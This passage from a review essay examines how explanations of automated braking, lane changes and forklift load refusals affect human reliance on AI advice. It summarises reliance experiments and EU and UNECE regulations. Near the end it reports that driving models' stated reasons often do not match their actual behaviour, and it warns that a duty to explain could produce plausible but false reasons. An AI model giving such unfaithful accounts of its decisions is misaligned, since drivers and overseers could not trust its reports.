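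Evidence is mixed for the common assumption that too many false alarms teach people to ignore true ones. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested warnings in road scenes and found that participants ignored them whether their reliability was high or low. Some earlier simulator studies found that false alarms reduced compliance, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found that people who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a critical event. None of these participants used the same warning all day for a year, as a forklift operator might.

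Manufacturers are more certain. Managers quoted by Werner warn that people eventually ignore constant alarms and that needless braking frustrates operators. Bosch Engineering, which supplies assistance systems, adds that the systems must not make drivers feel replaced. These claims are plausible and come from companies with many customers, but they are also arguments for buying better sensors, and neither company supports them with data on how operators behave.

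Refused loads would be a good first case to test, because the truck is stationary and researchers can set up the load safely. Trucks in half of the warehouses could display "Overload", and trucks in the other half could display the measured weight, the limit and the load centre. Randomising by warehouse would be better than by operator, since colleagues share trucks and would soon explain the messages to each other. The trial would also need some deliberately wrong readings, such as 1,800 kg for a crate that weighs 1,450 kg. Researchers could then count how often operators correct a bad load, report a faulty sensor, or switch to an older truck that does not refuse loads.

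## Experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice

A trial with refused loads would measure what operators do, whereas most of the driving studies asked people how a message made them feel. Experiments on AI advice outside vehicles usually record whether participants followed a recommendation and whether the recommendation was right. Participants mostly work at a screen, where researchers can deliberately include wrong advice without endangering anyone.

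### More agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong

If an AI is much better at a task than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies that found benefits from explanations had this weakness, since the AI would have done better without the person. The researchers therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users to test whether explanations produce complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

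Online workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions like those used for admission to US law schools. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had prepared. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

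People working alone judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly. When they also saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they got 89% right, which was better than the AI alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, and explanations didn't help significantly on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

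The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants had learned to rely on it less. Explanations therefore made people accept advice whether or not it was right in two of the three tasks, although the study is usually summarized as if this were true of all three.

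The comparison group also saw a confidence score, so the experiment shows only that an explanation adds little when people already have that score. Drivers usually see no confidence score when their car brakes automatically, so an explanation might help them more.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving participants arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. On each set of reviews, the AI was wrong in 7 of the 25 low-confidence cases and only 1 of the other 25, so the confidence score was a good guide to when people should be careful. Participants agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves. A driver who reads "possible obstacle" has the same problem, unless they can check by looking at the road.

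### Whether a check is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the benefit. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the advice without checking it.

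A simplified formula shows the trade-off. Suppose the advice is wrong with probability $q$ and following wrong advice costs $L$. A check costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of the errors. Checking is then worthwhile if

$$q\,d\,L > c$$

An explanation can help by lowering $c$ or raising $d$. Whether a person checks depends on their own estimate of $q$, so someone who believes the AI is never wrong has no reason to check, however easy checking is.

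Surprise should raise that estimate, because advice that conflicts with the person's own judgement is wrong more often, as in the data Berger's group pooled. Checking only the surprising recommendations may therefore be worthwhile even if checking every recommendation isn't.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on mazes, with 731 people in five studies. Each maze had four possible exits, and only one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone. In some versions, a highlighted line showed the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

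| What the study varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| Path as a line or in words ("left, up, right") | 340, half from the first study | More overreliance with words |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286, including 31 new people | Least overreliance when the mistake was most obvious |
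| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Value that people attached to explanations | 76 | Higher in harder mazes and for explanations that were easier to follow |

The written directions gave the same path as the line, but they did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. Participants had to match each word to a step in the maze, which is slow. The result strongly supports the idea that the effort of checking affects overreliance.

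In the third study, average overreliance was 0% with a version that turned the part of the path beyond the wall blue, which made the mistake hard to miss. But only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each. Even if all 45 decisions were independent, the result would be compatible with a true overreliance rate of about 6%.

It would also be hard to apply outside the experiment. The researchers could colour the path blue because they knew where it was illegal, but an AI with that information would not suggest the path. A car that could reliably label its obstacle as a shadow would likewise have no reason to brake. More realistically, the car could flag a disagreement between its radar and camera, but the flag would sometimes appear when there was a real pedestrian, so a driver couldn't treat it as proof of a mistake.

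These studies measured how often people accepted wrong advice. Judging whether people rely on advice appropriately also requires measuring how often they reject correct advice. The highlighted path raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes, which suggests that it didn't just make people suspicious, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

### One second or ten minutes

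The mazes illustrate Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help decisions to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. Their review lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24, the explanation didn't allow verification. Only three of those 24 showed complementary performance, and in all three, people did as well with just the recommendation and a confidence score. In the other five of the 29, the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance.

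The pattern calls for some caution because Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known, and it covers only five cases. But their claim agrees with the maze studies and explains why highlighting words in a review helps so little. A review can contain a few positive phrases and end negatively, so the reader still has to read all of it.

In an invented example, a factory scheduler, who decides the order of jobs, has ten minutes to accept or reject a plan that software proposes. The plan puts an urgent order second, which looks wrong. One plan in five is bad, a bad plan wastes 120 minutes, and a check catches 80% of the bad ones, so a check saves $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 120 \approx 19$ minutes on average. Checking the plan by rebuilding it by hand would take an hour, which is more time than the check saves and more than the scheduler has.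 If the software adds "steel for the urgent order arrives at 14:00", the scheduler can check the plan with a three-minute call to the storeroom.

A driver who has one second to react can't check a message if reading it and looking at the road take two seconds. The stakes are far higher for a driver, and higher stakes made people check more in the maze experiment, but motivation doesn't help when there isn't enough time. Only a message that directs a glance, such as "pedestrian, left", is quick enough.

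Even then, the check may be able to show that the system is right but not that it is wrong. Fok and Weld note that a valid path through a maze proves that a way out exists, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a driver who is told "obstacle ahead" and sees a pedestrian knows that the braking is right, but one who sees only a parked van finds the explanation almost impossible to check, because a pedestrian may be behind the van. An empty lane on an open motorway is much better evidence of phantom braking.

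For the rest, the driver needs to have decided on a rule beforehand, such as letting the car brake unless the whole lane is visible and empty. Training, or an explanation after an earlier event, can help the driver form that rule. A forklift operator whose load has been refused is in a situation closer to the scheduler's, because the truck is stationary and looking for a gap between the crate and the fork face takes a few seconds.

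If the user has to choose between alternatives, the explanation may need to cover all of them. Fok and Weld describe the problem of finding which of a maze's three exits has the shortest path. They expect that showing only the path to the recommended exit won't help much, but that showing the paths to all three will. They haven't tested this, but the idea applies directly to a car that recommends an unfamiliar route. The message "34 minutes, your usual route 51" gives the driver a comparison that "34 minutes" alone doesn't, and a traffic report can confirm it.

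### What people want when the output surprises them

Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill came closest to studying counter-intuitive decisions in general. They asked whether the explanation people want depends on what they expected the system to do. The table applies the types of explanation they studied to an invented case, in which a car slows from 50 to 30 km/h although the driver expected it to keep its speed.

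| Type | What it tells the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Which features of the input led to the output | "The sign on the right reads 30" |
| Counterfactual | What would have led to another output | "Without that sign, the car would have stayed at 50" |
| Mechanistic | How the system's internal workings produced the output | "A sign that the camera reads overrides the map" |

According to the theory that people ask why P happened instead of Q, someone who expected Q should want a counterfactual explanation that mentions Q. The workshop talk *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) describes how the pair tested this in a study published in 2021. They expected factual explanations to suit the system's correct predictions and counterfactual explanations containing the expected output to suit incorrect ones. They measured satisfaction with the explanation,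 understanding of the system, performance and the perceived need for further interaction.

The results supported the first half of this hypothesis but not the second. A counterfactual that named what the person had expected was not the right explanation for a surprising output, although theory suggested it would be.

Riveiro and Thill (2022) followed up in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* by asking people what explanations they would want instead. Participants read scenarios in which software classified a text, and the result either matched or contradicted their expectation. One group chose from a list of explanation types, while the other group of 55 people answered in their own words.

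Most participants wanted no explanation when the output matched their expectation, and those who did want one preferred the factual type. When the output contradicted their expectation, the answers they chose from the list were spread across the explanation types, while their free answers slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation.

One plausible reason is that a person who thinks the software has made a mistake wants to know how it could happen. "The sign reads 30" doesn't help a driver who has seen that the sign belongs to a side road. A driver who knows that camera readings override the map can understand the mistake and predict the next one. Riveiro suggests that mechanistic explanations may suit people who are still learning how a system works, and that counterfactuals could become more useful once they know the basics. That would favour explaining the mechanism during a forklift operator's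 training and using the display only to explain decisions about the particular load.

The preference was slight, though, and it depended on how the researchers asked. Riveiro and Thill think that differences in how questions are asked may explain some of the disagreement between other studies. A carmaker that surveys its customers may also find different preferences with a list of ready-made messages than with an open question.

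Other experiments seem to contradict the result, but both sets of results may be right, because the experiments use the word "mechanistic" differently. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* cites studies in which people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than mechanistic ones and could predict the system better after reading the counterfactual ones. In one of those studies, a system judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit, and the mechanistic explanation was that drinking five units had put the person over it. Riveiro and Thill would probably call that explanation factual, because it gives the input but leaves out how the system works.

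The more serious limitation is that the 2021 hypothesis was based on treating surprising outputs as incorrect. People who catch a mistake naturally want to know what caused it. But when a forklift is right not to lift a crate, the operator needs to know that it is right and what to do about the load, and might well prefer a counterfactual explanation. The 2022 study also did not test whether people made better decisions with the explanations they preferred.

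*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) supports this distinction. It compared causal and counterfactual explanations for smart homes and offices, where fixed rules control devices such as lamps. The 17 participants preferred causal explanations under time pressure and for their simpler wording, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the result fits giving a short cause during braking ("pedestrian, left") and a remedy for a refused load ("drive the forks fully in").

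Their software also drops most changes that the user can't make, such as different weather, before it composes a counterfactual. This filter would be sensible for a forklift too, because an operator in the middle of a shift can't use an explanation like "The truck would go faster if the manager had not set a limit", even if it is true.

### Guessing what the user expected

Spillner and colleagues note that when a counter-intuitive decision is between only two options, the user must have expected the one the system didn't choose. With three or more, the system has to ask or guess what the user expected.

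Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared one-sided and contrastive explanations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, presented at a 2025 conference. In an online experiment, 628 people chose exercises for somebody. One group had no AI support. Another received the usual one-sided explanation, which lists everything in favour of the AI's choice. The other three groups received contrastive explanations, which covered only the differences between the AI's choice and an alternative. The alternative was random for one group, the participant's own first choice for another, and a model's prediction of what an average person would choose for the third.

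Participants who saw the predicted alternative became better at making the decision themselves than those who saw one-sided explanations, and their accuracy with the AI was no lower. Asking participants to choose first gave no significant advantage in learning or accuracy and left them feeling less competent and less independent. The random alternative seemed to work less well than the predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant.

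A guess about the average user was good enough, which is encouraging for vehicles because they often cannot ask the user. The guess is easy for an overloaded forklift, because most operators who are surprised by a refusal will have relied on the rated capacity. Drivers' expectations of a braking car vary more, and an average would hide the differences.

The gain in skill also matters because a person who understands the task can better reject wrong advice later. However, Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, and choosing exercises involves neither danger nor time pressure.

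### Counting the right changes of mind

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers usually ask participants for an answer, show them the advice, and then let them revise their answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026, 20 used this procedure. It allows researchers to calculate two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which about half of the reviewed experiments use.

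Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and it is the share in which the person kept the right answer:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switched to right advice}}{\text{person wrong at first, AI right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{kept the right answer}}{\text{person right at first, AI wrong}}$$

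An invented example shows why both are necessary. Someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions. The person and the AI are both right in 60 and both wrong in 10. In 20 cases only the AI is right, and in 10 only the person is. The person never changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Final answers that agree with the AI | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
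| None | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 82 | 78 |
| Persuasive | 16 of 20 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 94 | 78 |
| Easy to check | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 88 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation does not change accuracy, but it produces the highest agreement of the three. The two measures show that it helped the person accept correct advice but also made them give up their own correct answers. The AI alone would have scored 80, so only the explanation that is easy to check achieves complementary performance.

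Making people decide before they see the AI's advice is a known way of reducing overreliance, as Buçinca and colleagues mention, because it forces them to think about the task. Drivers aren't asked to commit to a decision before the car brakes, so experiments that use the two-step procedure may underestimate how readily people accept a wrong intervention by a vehicle.

Fok and Weld argue that reliance should be judged by whether the person follows whichever party is expected to do better in that situation, not by the outcome. They call the first strategy-graded reliance and the second outcome-graded reliance. Suppose a car is right in 95% of the cases where it brakes beside a parked van and the driver sees no hazard. A driver who lets it brake every time is acting sensibly, but an outcome-graded score counts the other 5% as overreliance.

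This objection is fair for emergency braking, where the driver can't know the outcome in time. But a strategy can be reasonable and still miss errors that a better explanation would have revealed, so researchers should report outcomes as well. They also need to record what happens after a rejection, because a driver who rightly overrides the braking still has to drive well afterwards. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time and two people who can always tell when it is right. With its help, the first person's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and the second's from 50% to 55%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, but the second makes far more mistakes because they are less accurate without it.

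### High ratings without better decisions

Trust questionnaires don't measure whether people accept or reject advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that providing the information worked.

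People do not always perform better with the AI help they rate more highly. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment with measures that forced people to think before accepting advice. Participants did best in the versions they liked and trusted least. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of the people judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations from an expert, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but the explanations did not make people significantly more accurate.

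Trust and reliance sometimes rise and fall together. In a 2008 study of a system for identifying friend and foe in combat, also described by Mehrotra and colleagues, people who didn't know how reliable the system was trusted it less and relied on it less than people who did. But a trust score can't show whether the two match, because it gives one number for the whole system, while appropriate reliance depends on treating the system's right and wrong decisions differently. A driver who rates their trust at 5 out of 7 may override every phantom braking event or none of them.

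### From the screen to the driver's seat

In their review of experiments, Raees and Papangelis found that forcing people to think and offering a second opinion had positive effects on appropriate reliance. They found no positive effect from explanations that showed similar examples or listed the important features, or from displaying the AI's uncertainty.

Most of the methods that worked need time. A forklift could require the operator to confirm the load's position before a second attempt at lifting, which would make the operator think briefly and cause little delay. Emergency braking leaves no time for such a step. A second opinion is easier to adapt to vehicles, because a vehicle with two kinds of sensor can compare their readings before involving the person.

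The tendency to accept explained advice probably extends to vehicles. Riveiro reports that drivers in a 2018 simulator study followed fuel-saving advice more often when the system explained it. The study measured adherence, so it can't show whether the drivers would have rejected bad advice.

Automatic interventions are harder to compare with these experiments. A person at a screen has to accept a recommendation before anything happens, but a car brakes on its own, and a driver who does nothing accepts its decision. This should increase overreliance, especially among drivers who are unsure. However, most of the Tesla drivers who reported phantom braking overrode it, since they could see that the lane was empty. Being able to check easily seems to have mattered more than having to act to stop the braking, at least among drivers who complained.

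The participants also differ from the people in vehicles. Twenty of the 22 reviewed experiments used laypeople, often online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Trained forklift operators can check a load far better than laypeople, but the evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people judge when to rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis note that people without expertise tend to over-rely on AI as tasks become harder, though they also list one study in which domain knowledge had a negative effect. An operator who has often lifted similar crates may quickly notice a faulty sensor, but may also blame a sensor that is working correctly.

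## What the law requires cars and forklifts to tell the driver

A new European law will require some forklifts to tell the operator what they are about to do and why. The international rules for driver assistance require a car to have a good reason before it proposes a lane change, but they generally don't require it to tell the driver the reason.

The forklift rule is in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers products that are new to the EU market, so a warehouse can keep its existing trucks as they are. It excludes motor vehicles covered by Regulation 2018/858, the EU's approval law for cars and lorries. UN Regulation No 171, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars with systems that steer and control speed together.

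### Which forklifts have to give a reason

Section 1.1.6(g) of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III requires manufacturers to adapt certain machines so that each one communicates its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why", in a way that operators can understand. Neither text comes closer than this to requiring a what-message and a why-message.

The clause applies only "where relevant", and only to machinery that has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can work at "varying levels of autonomy". It uses "such as" to introduce what the machine will do and why, so these are only examples, and a manufacturer could argue that another form of communication is enough. The phrase "planned actions" also fits a truck that is about to slow for a crossing much better than one that has just refused a load.

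The clause is in a list of ergonomic principles whose stated aim is to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. A message that reassures operators every time might meet that aim without helping them tell a correct stop from a false one.

"Self-evolving" isn't among the 36 terms defined in the regulation. The best clue to its meaning is recital 55, in the introductory text, which concerns when an independent body has to assess safety software. It limits that requirement to systems with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches" and excludes software that can't learn or evolve. The recital doesn't govern the duty to communicate, but that duty uses the same expression, which probably has a similar meaning there.

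On that reading, the duty to explain doesn't apply to a fixed speed limiter. A truck that slows whenever it crosses a wire in the floor follows a rule that somebody programmed and that doesn't change over time.

A camera that recognises people is much harder to classify. Suppose the manufacturer trains it on a million images and then freezes the software before selling the truck. On a narrow reading, which fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving", nothing evolves once the truck is in use, so the camera is no different from the speed limiter. On a wider reading, the reference to machine learning includes any behaviour that came from training. This reading fits recital 54's concerns about data dependence and opacity, since a frozen network is just as opaque as one that is still learning.

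Even on the wider reading, the manufacturer could argue that the camera has only one task and therefore doesn't operate with varying levels of autonomy. Until a court or official guidance settles the matter, two manufacturers of similar cameras could reach opposite conclusions about the clause.

| Invented system | Does it learn? | Does the duty to say why apply? | How hard is it to give a faithful reason? |
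|---|---|---|---|
| Slow zone marked by a wire | No | No | Easy |
| Load limit based on weight and load centre | No | No | Easy |
| Person detector, fixed before sale | Only before sale | Open to dispute | Hard |
| Person detector that keeps learning in the warehouse | Yes | Probably | Hardest |

The duty is therefore most likely to apply to systems whose decisions are hardest to explain accurately. A truck that won't lift an 1,800 kg crate could easily display the weight, the limit and the load centre, but this clause doesn't require it to. This makes some sense, because an employer can teach drivers a fixed rule once, before their first shift, while even the manufacturer may not be able to predict what a learned system will do.

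Other parts of the regulation partly fill the gap. All machinery must have the indicators needed for safe operation, and the operator must be able to read them from the control position. Manufacturers must also adapt the interface to the foreseeable characteristics of operators, whether or not the machine learns. An inspector could use these provisions to object to a display that shows only "Overload", but neither mentions reasons.

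The regulation also requires manufacturers to first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the risks that remain. A manufacturer therefore can't use a good message to make up for a sensor it could reasonably have improved.

### A record that the operator can't demand

Section 1.2.1 requires learning machines with software-based safety systems to be able to record data on their safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for a year, "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A separate log of interventions and safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each software upload.

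These records could answer many questions about a stop. Suppose a truck brakes hard in March and sheds its load, and the operator says that nobody was there. An authority can obtain the decision data if it asks in November, but by the following April the data may be gone. This provision doesn't give the operator or the employer a right to the data at any time, though the employer may want to know whether the same corner causes a false stop every week.

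Restricting access protects operators from an employer who would use the log to monitor them. But the manufacturer has to build the recording function anyway, so showing the operator one line from the log, such as "Stopped: person detected, rear left", would probably take little extra work. The regulation requires the record and, for some machines, the message, but it doesn't require the two to match, so a truck could record one cause and display another that is easier to understand.

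### A reason the car must have

Under UNECE's rules, a car may propose a manoeuvre for the driver to confirm only if there is "a justifiable reason" for it. In the original version of the rules, even after the driver confirms, the car may start the manoeuvre only if that reason still exists, the target lane is free, and the car can resume stable control afterwards.

Suppose a car catches up with a slow lorry on a motorway and proposes to overtake. The driver presses a button to confirm, but the lorry then takes an exit. There is no longer a reason to overtake, so the car must stay in its lane. To a driver who didn't see the lorry leave, this looks like a fault.

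Paragraph 5.5.4.1 requires the car to tell the driver, among other things, whether the system is active, any manoeuvre it intends or is carrying out, any action the driver needs to take, any failures detected, and any limits the system has reached or is approaching. Messages must be unambiguous and timely, and must encourage the driver to understand the system's "intended control outputs", meaning what the car is about to do with the steering, brakes or motor. The paragraph does not require the car to state the reason for a manoeuvre.

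A few of the required messages contain a cause. A driver who learns that a sensor has failed also learns why the assistance is ending. If a car is going to take a bend with a sideways acceleration above 3 m/s², it must display information about the driving situation that may cause this, presumably something like "Sharp bend". These exceptions apply only to particular situations, which don't include a proposed lane change.

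The rules for refusals are similar. If the car suppresses a lane change, it must clearly inform the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. "Lane change cancelled" would be enough. The car doesn't have to give a reason, such as "motorcycle behind, left", even though that would help the driver know where to look before attempting the same lane change by hand.

The requirement for a reason also doesn't cover phantom braking. The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or its original direction of travel. A car that brakes in its lane isn't performing a manoeuvre, so this paragraph doesn't require a "justifiable reason" for the braking. Instead, the deceleration must remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic, unless safety requires harder braking.

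The later 01 series of amendments to the regulation comes closer to addressing phantom braking. When a system is trying to hold a constant speed and there are no outside disturbances, it must aim to minimise unreasonable changes in speed (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). This rule governs how the car drives, and it would help a driver more than an explanation of each false braking event. However, the regulation uses "aim to" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet, and the paragraph gives no numerical threshold for an unreasonable change.

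### Lane changes the car starts by itself

The original regulation reserved a place for manoeuvres that the system starts itself but contained no specific rules allowing them. It included a general sentence that, where possible, the driver should receive information at least three seconds beforehand. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules later voted 41 to 0 to remove references to such manoeuvres because people might misinterpret them.

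The 01 series introduced the missing rules. It became binding on 26 September 2025, after no country that applies the regulation objected within six months (United Nations, 2025). A car may now start a lane change without the driver's confirmation, but only on a motorway or its slip roads, and only while the system requires the driver's hands on the wheel.

A manoeuvre started by the system must also have a justifiable reason. The Official Journal of the European Union lists reaching the programmed destination, following the flow of traffic, and safety as examples. The manufacturer's documentation must explain the traffic situations in which the system may start a manoeuvre. This gives the driver a general explanation, but they may have read it months before the car changes lanes.

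The driver must have enough time and an easily accessible way to reject the announced manoeuvre. After a rejection, the car must not start the same manoeuvre again unless the circumstances change or a collision is imminent. This spares the driver from having to reject it every few seconds, but it also makes a mistaken rejection more serious.

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h and its map data shows that the right-hand lane closes in 800 metres, which is 24 seconds away. The car announces "Changing left", but the driver sees an empty lane ahead and rejects the change. If the car had announced "Right lane closed in 800 metres", which takes about 2.8 seconds to say, the driver could have accepted the change or at least looked for the sign. Either announcement would apparently satisfy the regulation.

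The new rule on timing provides the strongest argument that the second announcement is compulsory. It replaces the fixed three seconds with a requirement that the car aim to inform the driver early enough to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic situation, given the complexity of the manoeuvre and the number of other road users. Arguably, nobody understands a lane change without knowing its purpose. But the rule regulates the timing of the information, not its content, and a manufacturer could reasonably reply that a driver who sees a left arrow and a clear lane has understood the manoeuvre. The new requirement is also much harder to test than a fixed three seconds.

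A car must not start a manoeuvre of its own if the reason for it disappears. If the driver has confirmed the manoeuvre, the amendments only require the car to aim not to start it, whereas the original version prohibited starting it. The weaker requirement makes some sense because the driver has agreed to the manoeuvre, but a driver who was never told the reason can't notice that it no longer exists.

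| | Machinery Regulation, section 1.1.6(g) | UN Regulation 171 with the 01 series |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Machines with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant | Vehicles with systems that steer and control speed together |
| Need for a reason | Not in this clause | Yes, for manoeuvres the car proposes or starts |
| Message about the action | Yes | Yes |
| Message about the reason | Yes, as an example of what to communicate | Only in special cases |
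| Timing | Before a planned action | Before and during a manoeuvre |
| User's right to refuse | Not in this clause | The driver confirms or can reject |

### The changes adopted in 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum adopted a further set of amendments, the 02 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). At the same sessions it adopted a new UN regulation for automated driving systems, which go beyond driver assistance because they perform the whole driving task.

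GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the proposal for the 02 series. Cars will be able to start manoeuvres themselves away from motorways, and also while the system isn't prompting the driver to hold the wheel. The proposal strengthens driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities. The summary doesn't mention a duty to tell the driver the reason for a manoeuvre. If the 02 series follows the same six-month procedure as the 01 series, it can't become binding before late December 2026.

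Explanations will matter more on these roads. On a motorway, a car usually changes lanes to overtake, follow its route or avoid a closed lane, and the driver can often guess which. In a town, it might move over for a cyclist, a delivery van, a turning bus or something it has misread, and the driver has less time to work out why.

At a working-party meeting in January 2026, some governments had doubts about the pace of change. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each new series adds uses and isn't meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. That doesn't show the earlier versions were safe enough, because the absence of a known deficiency isn't evidence of safety. The working party's chair added that any regulation should improve safety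 and that data from all delegations would be welcome.

Norway also warned that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that in May the task force asked for feedback on how the existing provisions work in practice, and planned to pause its work until it received that feedback and concrete proposals. This would be a good opportunity to find out how often drivers reject a manoeuvre and whether they are right to.

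### The AI Act and a voluntary standard

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets more general rules for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Neither article requires the system to explain each decision to the person at the controls.

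These articles don't apply directly to AI in cars that need approval under Regulation 2018/858, so a driver can't rely on Article 13 to demand a reason for a lane change. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

Forklifts are closer to the Act's scope. The 2024 text applies the high-risk requirements to machinery if the AI is a safety component and an independent body has to assess the product. A machine-learning system that detects people and stops the truck might qualify, but a fixed speed limiter wouldn't. The requirements were originally due to apply to AI built into products from August 2027. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a forklift manufacturer needs to check the current text for the date and the treatment of machinery.

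IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard, deals more directly with "why" questions. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems from level 0 to level 5, separately for users and other groups. At level 3, a user can ask why the system has just done something and immediately get a short explanation. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a given situation.

A forklift operator whose truck won't lift a load could use both functions, first asking why the mast stopped and then whether it would rise with 200 kg less on the forks. For a car, the level-3 question is useful mainly after the event. The standard is binding only if a customer, a contract or a law adopts it. Testing whether the truck answers a "why" question is far easier than testing whether the answer is true.

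### Duties to explain or tests of control

One view is that manufacturers will show drivers the reasons for a car's decisions only if the law requires it. Manufacturers decide what their vehicles display, and a buyer can hardly compare the quality of explanations in a showroom. UN Regulation 171 already requires the car to check that the reason for a proposed manoeuvre still exists, so in principle the software could display that reason. Under the present rules, the approval authority learns much more than the driver about why the car acts as it does.

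If the law required an explanation for every braking event, manufacturers might supply a plausible sentence whether or not it gave the real reason. In the tests of driving models that write their own reasons, changing the stated reason often had little effect on the path. The Machinery Regulation requires a comprehensible message, but a false reason can also be comprehensible. Requiring explanations could therefore produce more unfaithful ones than there are now.

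The opposing view is that rules should test whether the driver is attentive and can take control, whatever the display shows. UNECE largely takes this approach. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object. The driver must also be able to override the system by pressing the accelerator or brake harder than it does. Engineers can measure all of this on a test track without asking drivers what they understood.

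The rules on attention also limit how long an explanation can be. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as watching the road. If a driver looks down to read, the following must happen at the latest:

| Time since the driver looked away | Required response |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Instruction to take control |
| 18 s | The car starts to bring itself to a safe stop |

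At 100 km/h, the car covers 139 metres before the first request. Under the 01 series, the car can't start a manoeuvre of its own within seven seconds of such a request. A driver who spends six seconds reading why the car wants to change lanes may therefore prevent the change. The limits are much too long to use as targets for reading time, but they show that a text-heavy explanation conflicts with the rest of the regulation.

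Tests of control can miss a driver's inattention or confusion. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring can't directly assess whether someone is mentally disengaged, and a driver who is looking straight ahead may not know why the car is slowing. Easy control also carries a risk, because a driver who can end phantom braking by pressing the accelerator can end correct braking for an unseen pedestrian the same way.

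Information material doesn't solve this either. UNECE notes that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand it. The 01 series therefore requires cars that start their own manoeuvres to prompt the driver, while the car is parked, to confirm having read and understood the material. The prompt must appear at least once a month, or every three months if the car can tell users apart, until the car has registered the driver's answer. Many drivers will presumably press "yes" without reading the material, as they do with website terms.

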